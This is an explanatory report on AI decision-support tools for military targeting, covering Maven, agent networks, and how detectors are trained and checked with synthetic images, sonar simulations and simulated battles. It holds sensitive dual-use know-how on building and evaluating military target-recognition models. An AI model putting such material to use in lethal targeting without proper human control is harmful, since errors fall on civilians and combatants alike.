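# Decision-support models with limited or synthetic data in military targeting

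## What targeting decision-support models do, and why real data are scarce

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, with which weapon and in what order. Staffs base these choices on drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted signals, written reports, and lists of places they may not strike. A decision-support system is software that analyses this information and gives a person a finding, a ranking or a recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

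Armed forces have used decision-support software for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone can check the formula. Newer systems use machine learning. Developers collect many examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so it can't be checked by reading it. People learn how well such a model works almost entirely by testing it on cases where they already know the right answer, and those cases are scarce in war.

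### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the military process of finding, identifying, approving, striking and assessing a target. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides it into six phases: commanders set objectives; staffs develop and prioritise targets; staffs analyse which capabilities could deal with them; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the missions; and analysts assess the results.

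For air strikes this takes about three days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the 72-hour American schedule: 12 hours for guidance, 24 for developing and nominating targets, 30 for matching them to weapons and aircraft, and 6 for writing the order, with some overlap between stages. One cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. Much of the coordination still happens in spreadsheets and slides, and a planner with an old copy may keep a target that colleagues have since moved to the no-strike list. Because the manual process also produces errors, a fair test of any software compares it with that process as well as with perfection.

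Targets that appear too late to be included in the plan go through a quicker procedure called dynamic targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff targeting manual (2018) divides it into find, fix, track, target and engage, followed by assessment. Italy's national comment on NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places positive identification, the confirmation of what the target is, in the fix step. A mistake in identification at this early stage therefore affects every later step.

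### What the software returns

Vendors' products mix many tasks. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts these tasks into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Four outputs matter most in the targeting cycle, and errors are much easier to spot in some of them than in others.

Object detection is the simplest task. The model receives a picture or a frame of video and returns a box around an object, a label, and usually a confidence score. It can miss a missile launcher or label a lorry as one. It can also give a wrong label a high confidence score, a fault that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out in current classifiers. Even when the label "truck" is correct, the picture may show nothing about who is driving the truck or whether the law permits an attack.

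Nomination and ranking software takes detections, intelligence reports and the commander's priorities and returns an ordered list of targets. The same kind of software can start from one target and rank the aircraft or guns that could reach it. An entry on the target list may be the wrong object, the right object ranked too high or too low, or something that was a valid target last week but no longer is. Ranking errors are hard to score because the right order depends on what the commander wants, and two competent officers may rank the same ten targets differently.

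Estimates of civilian harm begin from a proposed strike location. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, engineers from the data company Palantir describe a tool that searches a circle around the target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. The customer sets the radius and picks the data sets, which always include the global No Strike List. A companion tool can scan photographs, social media posts and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians, and the user confirms or rejects each sign. The dangerous error is an empty result when people are present. This can happen even without a malfunction, because the No Strike List may be out of date, the radius may be too small, or nobody may have selected the useful data set. After the strike, investigators may never establish who was there.

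A course of action is a proposed plan for reaching a military goal, including which forces to use and in what order. A model that proposes courses of action takes a description of the situation, the available forces and the commander's intent, and returns one or more plans. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a research tool that lets leaders express intent by drawing on a shared map, because conveying intent to machines across a team has been a major obstacle. Some errors in a plan are mechanical, such as an aircraft without enough fuel to return, and ordinary software can catch them. Other errors are wrong assumptions about the enemy. A plan may also be worse than the one a good staff would have written, and there is no record of how the rejected plan would have turned out.

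Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a similar distinction within air planning. They think software is well suited to scheduling aircraft across missions, since parcel companies solve a comparable problem every day. They doubt that it can reliably choose weapons and plan a mission's tactics, and would leave that to experienced people.

### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

The best-known product of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System. According to Lawfare, it began when a Pentagon team paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The resulting demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Project Maven formally began in April 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew the next year after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

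Maven now brings many feeds together on one map. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts review the labels. In the same program, a user can select a detection, compare the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users query the data in plain English and can draft courses of action. Anthropic's Claude filled that role until spring 2026, when a dispute between the company and the Pentagon led to an order for contractors to remove it. Test results for the old model do not carry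 over to its replacement.

The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). His office, which oversees Maven, has been called the Super Intelligence Office since November, according to Newsroom America.

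Officials also point to Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. They cite more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill) and 13,000 in 38 days (Harper), an average of about 340 a day. The Army claims that 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell of 2,000. These figures all measure pace, not the share of the system's findings that were right.

The newest decision-support tools are software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf. The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026, based partly on Palantir's work for Maven. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to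 the same release. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official outside the project was more wary of agents in general, calling it a major challenge to keep track of how every agent performs.

Agents change what the person at the end has to judge. An analyst who doubts a yellow box can look at the image underneath, but a commander given a finished option sees the product of several earlier findings, and their errors accumulate. If five steps are each right 95 percent of the time and fail independently, all five are right only about 77 percent of the time. The person's approval may also be the last human act before the strike. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir's platform can automate the link from sensor to weapon once an operator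 approves a target.

### Right and wrong findings

To score a model, testers need ground truth, meaning what each object or person really was. They also need a held-out test set, which is data they use only to measure performance, not for training. A model trained on the test cases may score well just by memorizing them.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. The figures below are invented.

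| | Really a launcher | Really something else |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 90 (correct finding) | 198 (false alarm) |
| Model does not flag it | 10 (miss) | 9,702 (correctly passed over) |

Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, here 90 of 288, or 31 percent. More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, although the model mislabels only 2 percent of the harmless objects. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The model labels 97.9 percent of the objects correctly, and a program that never flagged anything would label 99 percent correctly.

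The cause is the base rate, which is how common true targets are among everything the model examines. In the table it is 1 percent. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the share of harmless objects that the model wrongly flags, and *b* for the base rate. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If half the objects in the test set are launchers, the same detector still has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm share of 2 percent, but its precision rises to 98 percent even though the model has not improved. Testers who collect rare objects for a test set can easily produce this effect accidentally, so a precision figure is of little use without the base rate.

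Validation means gathering evidence that a model is accurate enough for one stated use. The detector in the table might be accurate enough to direct analysts to pictures worth a second look, where a false alarm wastes a minute of someone's time. Evidence that it is accurate enough for that use would not validate it for nominating targets.

Operators can rely on a model's output too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, for instance by approving all 288 flags. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though the machine is accurate enough to rely on. Both definitions depend on accuracy, so the shortage of test data also makes operators harder to study. Without a measured error rate, nobody can tell whether an officer who accepts nine recommendations in ten is trusting the model too much or too little.

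### Why real examples are few

Armed forces have a lot of data, but too few examples that show the things that matter and have labels there is good reason to trust. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. But a model learns little about launchers from a million frames of empty road.

Secrecy explains some of the scarcity. At the conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said his department cannot use computing power from commercial data centres to train models on classified data. So examples may exist that the people building a model cannot use. Even a military's data about itself can be hard to assemble. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data their proposed planning tools would need is kept by individual units, in slides and home-made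 spreadsheets.

The equipment of most interest is also rare, and its owner tries to conceal it. Probasco and colleagues describe this as a small-data problem that comes with having an adversary. If a country owns a dozen launchers of some type, there are only a dozen to photograph, and a hundred pictures of one launcher are much less useful than pictures of a hundred different launchers.

Many of these objects are in denied areas, where the other side's defences keep aircraft and observers out. The available images may come from a different height, angle or sensor than the ones the model will process in use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a classifier trained on sharp images may do poorly if only coarse ones are available in combat. No one can inspect the object up close to confirm what it was, so a label may be only an analyst's best guess.

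Enemies also move, camouflage equipment, build decoys and change their habits once they learn what gives them away. Probasco and colleagues note that some are better than others at avoiding collection. This makes the data biased as well as scarce, because units that hid badly are over-represented. A detector can score well on those units and fail on the careful ones, which a commander may most want to find.

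Real data are also missing for wars that have not happened. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a war with China could involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, compared with a handful of daily sorties in the counter-terrorism campaigns. The targets would also be of a different kind, such as infrastructure and buried command posts rather than a man in a car. Records from Afghanistan are therefore no substitute for data from such a war. Past cases are also scarce for outcomes such as uprisings, for which Probasco and colleagues count hundreds at most.

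Distribution shift is a change between the conditions a model was trained or tested in and those it is used in. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a tank classifier that developers train on winter or European scenes and soldiers then use in a desert. Probasco and colleagues illustrate the problem with overhead pictures of Houston, Russia and Germany. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston might not be able to spot them in Russia or Germany. With plenty of real data, developers could cover more conditions, or at least find out where the model fails.

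Developers who lack real examples often use synthetic data, which a simulator or a generative model produces. This can relieve the shortage, but the synthetic examples may be wrong, and producing more of them does not fix the error. If a simulator gives a launcher the wrong heat pattern, every image it makes of that launcher repeats the mistake. Comparing the images with real examples would expose the error, but developers who turned to simulation for lack of real examples have few to compare.

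How serious this is depends on what the simulator has to imitate. Probasco and colleagues expect simulated data to work only as far as it represents reality accurately. That is much easier to achieve for missiles, tanks, planes and ships, because engineers understand the mechanics and can run physical tests. They expect simulated data to work far less well where people's decisions drive the outcome. On that reasoning, synthetic pictures for an object detector are more likely to be reliable than synthetic battles for a model that proposes courses of action, because a battle depends on an enemy commander's choices.

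## How synthetic training data are made

Synthetic data are easy to produce in large numbers and take almost no work to label. Someone labelling a photograph must draw a box around the tank and identify its type, whereas a program that placed the tank in the scene already has its position and type.

Synthetic data differ from real data, and this difference, called the reality gap, makes a model trained on synthetic data do worse on real data. How the two differ depends on how developers made the synthetic data.

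### Rendering 3D models

The most established method starts with a 3D model of a vehicle. *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* (Heslinga, Fokkinga et al., 2024) describes how TNO, a Dutch research institute, uses this method. Software places the vehicle inside a 360-degree photograph of a landscape, which also supplies the light. It then randomly chooses a camera distance between 10 and 100 metres, the vehicle's rotation and tilt, its paint scheme and its fitted equipment, and renders the scene. Each run produces a new image with an exact label.

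Researchers usually score the resulting detector on real photographs by its mean average precision, or mAP. Suppose the photographs show three tanks, and the detector draws four "tank" boxes that are, from most to least confident, right, wrong, right and right. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, so at the three correct boxes it is 1, 2/3 and 3/4. The average precision for tanks is the mean of these three values, about 0.8. A tank the detector never finds counts as zero in this mean. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes of object.

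A predicted box counts as correct only if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For mAP50, the overlap must be at least 0.5. Plain mAP is usually averaged over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and is lower. Some papers write a score as 0.35 and others as 35, but neither means that the detector found 35 percent of the vehicles.

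A rendered image shows only what someone has modelled. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data*, examined why an earlier TNO detector classified some vehicle types correctly up to 85 percent of the time and others never. Accuracy rose with the number of polygons, the small flat faces that make up a 3D model. The T-90 tank model had more than 12,000 polygons, while the M109 howitzer model had 625. The detector also predicted several of the vehicles with highly detailed models far too often.

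The team then simplified the 3D models to about 1,000 polygons each to reduce the bias. The bias shrank, but one detector's mAP fell from 35.1 to between 29.6 and 32.2, depending on the method. Eker and colleagues conclude that developers should improve the crude models instead, and suspect surface texture or accurate shape may matter more than polygon count. Either way, this is a problem for military use because the vehicles that are hardest to photograph are probably also the hardest to model well.

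### Variation and fidelity

Variation is how many features of a simulated scene the developers change, and by how much. Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the real thing in the respects that matter for the task. A flawless render of one tank in one field at noon has high fidelity but almost no variation, while ten thousand crude renders of tanks in many kinds of light and landscape have high variation but low fidelity. Fidelity is different from detail. Heslinga and colleagues point out that an abstract simulation can have high fidelity if things in it behave as they really do.

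Synthetic images need to vary because neural networks learn shortcuts. If every simulated howitzer is the same green, the detector may learn to rely on the colour and miss a howitzer in desert paint. Developers can prevent this with domain randomization, which varies textures, lighting, backgrounds and poses widely, often beyond anything plausible. If the range is wide enough, real photographs fall within it. A detector trained on purple and brick-patterned howitzers can't rely on colour and has to use the shape, which real howitzers share.

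*Automating 3D Dataset Generation with Neural Radiance Fields* (2025) divides the reality gap between synthetic and real data into an appearance gap, in how objects and surroundings look, and a content gap, in what the scenes contain. Photorealistic rendering narrows the first, and randomization narrows the second. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review from TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) report that adding variation helped more than adding realism in several studies. They also doubt that developers can ever close the reality gap completely, because nobody can list in advance everything that will vary in the real world.

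TNO tested whether variation in simulated training images improves detection, at first with four vehicle types. The team made 800 images of each type, then reduced one kind of variation at a time, for instance by using four landscapes instead of 100, or a single paint scheme. Each reduction lowered the detector's score on real photographs. With full variation, the detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.76 and an mAP50 of 0.95 (Heslinga, 2024).

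A task with 15 types was much harder because several look alike. Heslinga and colleagues again made 800 simulated images per class, 12,000 in all, and tested on 449 real photographs from the web. Training on the simulated images alone gave an mAP of 0.338, which they considered too low for practical use. Adding two real photographs per class, 30 in all, raised it to 0.559, and using 24 per class raised it to 0.762. Simulated images with less variation gave worse results, both alone and combined with real photographs.

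The reason 30 real photographs had such a large effect is still unsettled, according to the review. Heslinga and colleagues think the simulated vehicles lacked some of the small details that separate similar types. If so, the problem is fidelity, and more random landscapes would not solve it. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that real images may also stop a detector from relying on shortcuts, such as a rendering artefact that happens to mark one class. They cite evidence that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, where the network combines simple cues into whole objects. A few photographs might be enough to change how it combines them.

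TNO also mapped how the detector represented simulated and real images internally. The two kinds formed clearly separate groups even in a model that did well on real photographs, so this separation does not by itself show that training has failed.

### Simulated objects in real recordings

Sonar developers often have plenty of background recordings but almost none of targets, so they can keep the real background and simulate only the object. TNO did this for unexploded bombs and shells on the seabed, using two dummy cylinders. One was water-filled aluminium, half a metre across and a metre long, and the other was smaller and solid. A physics program calculated how sound would bounce off each cylinder and make it ring, at different angles and burial depths, in sand and in mud. The team inserted more than 1,000 of these simulated echoes into real sonar data. It used several hundred echoes from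 real recordings for the harmless class, called clutter.

The team presented the echoes to its classifier in two forms. One was an ordinary sonar image, which shows where on the seabed the echoes came from. The other, called multi-aspect acoustic colour, shows how strongly the object responds at each frequency as the viewing angle changes. The second form can reveal what an object is made of, because objects ring at particular frequencies.

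The test set had 87 real recordings of the dummies and 153 of clutter. With sonar images, the classifier did almost as well on real targets as on simulated ones. With acoustic colour, it did substantially worse on the real ones. Both versions came from the same simulation, so the size of the reality gap depended on which information the classifier used. Heslinga and colleagues note that the acoustic-colour data had more noise relative to the signal, which may have made them more fragile. A developer therefore can't call a simulator realistic in general, because it may be good enough for one form of the data and misleading for another.

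This was a favourable case because the team knew the exact shape and material of both cylinders. It would know less about an enemy's mine. The method also has a weakness, because every training target was simulated and all the clutter was real. A classifier could therefore score well in training by telling simulated echoes from recorded ones, an approach that would fail on a real target. The good result with sonar images suggests that the classifier did not rely much on this difference there.

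Another TNO experiment tested classifiers for sonar that works over several kilometres, where the water distorts the echo. The classifiers did worst when their training data included nothing from the kind of water they were tested in. Adding simulated targets in that environment helped. The water was simulated too, so the experiment shows that a change of environment matters, but not that the remedy would work in a real sea.

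*Data augmentation for vehicle detection with diffusion-based object inpainting* (Snel, Eker and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 real frames of drone video in which buses, vans and trucks were rare compared with cars. A generative image model replaced some of the cars with a bus, van or truck from another frame and blended it into the scene.

Detection of buses improved as the team added up to ten times as many synthetic buses as real ones, but increasing this to twenty times brought no further improvement. Results for vans and trucks were mixed, and sometimes worse than with no synthetic vehicles. These videos contained only 44 different buses, and the method reused the same 1,000 frames. Snel and colleagues suggest trying more varied contexts next.

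### Generative image models

Most recent work uses diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To produce a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until the result fits a written description, called a prompt. General-purpose diffusion models were trained on few pictures of military vehicles, so they can draw a believable armoured car but cannot reliably draw a particular type.

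Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, dealt with this by adapting the FLUX image generator separately to each of the 15 vehicle types, using only 8 or 24 real photographs per type. A language model wrote new prompts, and each adapted generator produced 150 pictures. A ready-made detector drew the boxes, and each picture took the label of the vehicle type its generator had been adapted to. The team then trained a new detector on various mixtures of pictures and tested it on the same 449 photographs as in 2024. For the "outline-guided" pictures in the table, the generator also received the vehicle's outline from a 3D model. The scores are mAP50 on a scale of 100, averaged over three runs.

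| Training data | 8 real photographs per class | 24 real photographs per class |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and 3D simulation | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated and 3D simulation | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, outline-guided and 3D simulation | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The detector scored 26.6 when trained on 3D simulation alone and 48.8 when trained on generated pictures alone. The comparison is not quite fair, because the generators had already learned from the eight real photographs. When the detector also trained on those photographs, 3D simulation helped it more than generated pictures did. Fokkinga and colleagues attribute this to better coverage of shapes and viewpoints. The generators' main advantage is that they need no 3D model.

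The table also shows that, starting from eight real photographs per class, synthetic data helped about as much as sixteen more real photographs per class. All the synthetic help together raised the score from 62.9 to 82.7, and the extra photographs alone raised it to 83.1. For a common vehicle, finding the extra photographs may be easier than making synthetic data, but for a new enemy launcher they may not exist.

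The typical fault of these generators is failing to follow parts of the prompt, especially the viewpoint. For example, one picture did not match its prompt, which described a Boxer armoured vehicle half hidden behind boulders and seen from the front at an angle. Many pictures defaulted to a frontal or slightly turned view. Outlines from 3D models fixed the viewpoint, but using them meant that 3D models were needed again.

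With 24 photographs per class, the outlines helped little, and with training on generated pictures alone, the score dropped slightly, from 57.7 to 55.8. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest this is probably because the generator tends to produce frontal close-ups, which resemble the web photographs in the test set. If so, the scores partly reflect this flaw in the generator. Vehicles are also easy to find in close-ups, so the gains came mainly from classifying them correctly. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would recognize a vehicle that looks small from a drone far above.

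Other generation errors are obvious to anyone who knows the equipment. In *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, a study from the US military academy at West Point, Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024) show a generated picture in which many of the tanks have no main gun. They discarded pictures with obvious errors but kept some with minor ones, because flawless pictures were too hard to generate consistently. Their game-engine images showed hardly any of the smoke and poor visibility found in real drone footage from Ukraine.

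Mixing either kind of synthetic image with 508 real ones improved the main scores by roughly 10 percent. Training on synthetic images alone gave poor results. Training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards worked nearly as well as mixing them, but the reverse order brought no significant gain. The game-engine images gave better results on the final test set, while the generated ones mostly did better on the validation set, so the study doesn't show which kind is better.

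*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence so far on how much of the benefit of synthetic images comes from realism. A detector trained on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 86.6 on similar photographs, but only 56.8 on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The team used image-editing models to add foliage, netting or other camouflage to the training photographs. For comparison, it also trained a detector on photographs with black bars across them, which do not resemble camouflage.

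The black bars raised the score from 56.8 to 62.6, and the better of the two editing models raised it to 69.9. The bars therefore achieved a little under half of the improvement without any realism. They hide parts of the vehicle, so the detector has to learn to recognise it from the rest. Realistic edits do this too, and they also show what camouflage looks like. Using bars and realistic edits together gave 69.9 again, which suggests that the edits already provided the benefit of the bars.

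The synthetic images of multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military type that the editing models had probably seldom seen, were unrealistic and did not help. The score was 75.4 without synthetic data, 70.9 with the better model's edits and 66.5 with the other model's. The test set for this type had only 69 pictures and the scores varied between runs, so part of the drop may be due to chance. After the team adapted the better model with 14 real examples, the score rose to 76.5. A larger share of synthetic images raised it to 79.8 but lowered the result for camouflage overall. The editing models also distorted some vehicles, for instance by enlarging or removing a gun barrel.

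An image generator can't add information it was never given. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a comparison by Geng and colleagues. They trained some image classifiers on pictures generated by the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, and others on relevant real pictures selected from Stable Diffusion's training data. The classifiers trained on real pictures performed consistently better. Where suitable photographs already exist, finding them may therefore be more useful than generating new ones.

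*Diffuse the Object, Keep Its Label* (Malizia, Enting and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for making training images for humanitarian demining, where small objects lie hidden in vegetation. A model that handles both images and text builds a rough 3D scene from a photograph of the site. Placing 3D objects in this scene gives exact labels, and a diffusion model then makes the surfaces look like those at the site. A setting limits how much the diffusion model may change the object itself, where a missing part, such as a gun barrel, would do the most harm.

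A detector trained on these images matched or beat one trained on a larger set of real, labelled images from another site. The method needed only a handful of unlabelled local photographs to start from. This is good evidence that synthetic data can reduce distribution shift, at least when somebody can photograph the place beforehand, which is often not possible in denied areas.

### Text and plans from language models

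In the image studies, language models contribute to the training data indirectly. ChatGPT wrote the roughly 1,000 picture descriptions for the West Point study, and other teams have used language models to lay out scenes in a game engine. An odd description usually produces a visibly odd picture, which a person can discard.

Language models could also write training examples, such as intelligence reports for a model that has to sort real ones. A developer would supply a situation and a format, ask for many versions, and take the labels from the facts in the request. The reports would probably read well even when they were implausible. They would follow patterns in the language model's training data, which may include few real military reports, and they may lack the gaps and contradictions of reports written under fire. In the Finnish doctoral dissertation *War Machine Learning*, Vasankari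 (2026) finds that military generative AI depends on commercial models that fit military needs badly. It is hard to find published tests of how well models trained on machine-written reports handle real ones, so this method has much less evidence behind it than synthetic images do.

A language model can generate many courses of action with little effort, but they don't come with labels for whether they would have worked. To label a plan, developers have to play it out, usually in a simulated battle.

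### Simulated battles and their authors' assumptions

A simulated battle starts with a map, two forces and a set of rules. In an agent-based model, each simulated soldier observes, moves and fires according to those rules, with some randomness. The program logs positions, shots, losses and times. After many runs, developers have a large table of battle histories from which a model can learn, for example, how long an operation will take or which plan loses fewer soldiers. They can produce the table in advance for many kinds of mission, or during a mission from the current situation. Heslinga and colleagues expect that producing it during a mission may give more accurate results for that mission, but this requires an accurate digital copy of the battlefield.

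Some of the rules describe measurable things, such as how fast a soldier walks or how often a rifle hits at a given range, while others describe choices. *Leveraging Synthetic Data Generation for Military Decision Support Enhancement* (Bruzzone, Battista and colleagues, 2024) explains that makers of synthetic data usually begin by defining a data-generating process, which sets out the elements of the data and how they relate. In military simulators, this can include how commanders decide and react. The developers therefore have to write down how the enemy commander thinks or use a substitute, as TNO did in a village-clearing simulator whose enemy soldiers wander at random.

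The consequences are easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose the authors believe that an enemy who leaves a village is really retreating 95 percent of the time and setting a trap 5 percent of the time, and they write the simulator accordingly. A model that learns from *n* simulated withdrawals will estimate the share of real retreats with a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / *n*).

Suppose a simulator's designers guess that 5% of enemy withdrawals are traps. A model that estimates this rate from simulated battles will have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 withdrawals and 0.07 with 100,000. If the actual enemy sets a trap half the time, the model is wrong by about 45 points in both cases, because the extra battles only bring its estimate closer to the designers' guess. Its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right, would still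 look excellent on held-out battles from the same simulator.

*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) argues that synthetic battle data carry the assumptions of the military culture that produced them, including its ideas about how the enemy will fight the next war. When the enemy does something new, a classifier may have no category for it and assign it to the nearest familiar one. A novel attack could then appear on the screen as a routine movement, possibly with high confidence. Frequent retraining does not necessarily help, because each updated model may leave out the same thing.

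Adding detail to the simulator does not remove the blind spot. Simpson and colleagues argue that a highly detailed simulated battle is hard to validate and ties the model to a narrow set of scenarios, while a very abstract one covers more situations but relies more on its designers' broad beliefs about the enemy. They offer reasoning rather than experimental evidence. Their argument also applies to people, since a human staff trained in the same military culture may share the blind spot. Even so, officers can say that something looks strange, while a model restricted to fixed categories has to choose one of them.

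Scenario writers can randomize the enemy's aims, caution and skill so that the model doesn't depend on one script, much as image developers randomize the paint on a howitzer. This should help the model handle the variations the writers think of. But randomizing paint works because the howitzer's shape stays the same, and an enemy's behaviour may have no such constant feature. Opponents also choose their actions in response to the other side, whereas a random script doesn't respond.

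Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many simulated battles and adjusts its behaviour to win more often. A program that plays the enemy can find tactics that its developers never wrote down. But it can't use moves that the simulator leaves out, such as bribing a guard or spreading a false order, and it learns only to raise the score its developers chose. A real enemy might accept heavy losses for a political effect that the score leaves out. Vasankari also finds that reinforcement learning is hard to put into real use because high-fidelity simulators and operational data are scarce.

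Simpson and colleagues would divide the work between humans and machines according to how much context a decision needs and how much harm an error would do. When a volley of hypersonic missiles is incoming, they accept that full machine control may be worth the risk of a mistake, because doing nothing would be so harmful. They think context matters more than speed when deciding whether to launch such missiles.

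## Checking synthetic data and simulators against reality

A developer with 10,000 synthetic images or simulated battles needs to know whether they are close enough to real ones to be useful. The weakest check compares statistics of the real and synthetic data. A stronger check compares how a trained model represents the two kinds of data internally. The strongest trains a model on synthetic data and tests it on real data. All three checks need some real examples, and the strongest also needs trustworthy labels for them.

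### Comparing statistics

Developers can calculate some statistics directly from the pixels. Heslinga and colleagues list several, including structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching patches in two images. This works best when a synthetic image has a real counterpart showing the same scene. Without such pairs, developers compare the whole synthetic set with the whole real set, for instance by how much fine detail the images contain. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite research in which synthetic images varied less than real ones in their finest detail, probably because the synthetic textures were less varied.

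The best-known way to compare whole sets is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Inception is a neural network that learned from everyday photographs. It turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, that summarise what the image looks like. The FID is then

FID = |*m*ᵣ − *m*ₛ|² + Tr(*C*ᵣ + *C*ₛ − 2√(*C*ᵣ*C*ₛ)).

Here *m* is the list of average feature values in the real set (r) or the synthetic set (s). *C* is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The FID is zero if the two sets have the same averages and covariances, and it rises as the differences between them grow.

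A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about two million separate entries, and a few dozen images are too few to estimate them well. The kernel inception distance, or KID, avoids estimating this matrix by comparing images in pairs. It adds the average similarity within the real set to the average similarity within the synthetic set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (2026) describes KID as generally the more reliable of the two when samples are few.

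According to *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring data quality in medical AI, a good FID value depends on the data and the task, so there is no pass mark and the FID is mainly useful for comparing versions of a data set. The formula also assumes that the features follow a bell-shaped distribution. This is reasonable for ordinary photographs but may be wrong for unusual images, which could well include sonar and radar.

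FID and KID also don't depend on the labels. If a developer swapped the T-72 and T-62 labels in a synthetic set, both distances would stay the same, but a detector trained on the set would mistake each tank for the other.

Distance measures such as Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) can also miss a poor choice of scenes. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (Nam, Yeo and Kim, 2026) ranked 20 sets of aerial pictures by their distance from a real reference set. One set came from the same footage as the reference but covered only a narrow part of it. Others came from different footage but had a balanced mix of scenes, which the team considered better for training. FID still ranked the narrow set closer to the reference, with an average rank of 6.5 (1 is closest), compared with 12.5 for the best-ranked balanced set.

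Nam and colleagues then grouped the pictures by the number and size of the objects they show, and compared pictures within each group. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The best version of their method had rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.96 with the accuracy of detectors trained on the candidate sets. Plain FID also did well, at 0.91 and 0.89, but the synthetic sets in these experiments had nearly the same mix of objects and differed only in appearance.

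In a less encouraging test, *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026) used six image generators to make pictures of traffic signs, pedestrians and potted plants. They added the pictures to real training data in seven amounts and scored each detector on real photographs. The amount of synthetic data affects both the statistics and the detector's accuracy, so the team removed that effect before comparing the generators. After that, no single statistic predicted accuracy consistently. For potted plants, a lower KID went with a better detector, with a rank correlation of 0.47, but for traffic signs the relationships were weaker.

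A very bad score is therefore a useful warning, and a good one is only a reason to continue checking.

### Comparing what a model has learned

A model under development turns each image into a list of features before it gives an answer. Developers can compare these lists to see whether real and synthetic images have similar features. The lists are too long to plot, so programs such as t-SNE and UMAP reduce each one to a point on a flat map, placing similar lists close together.

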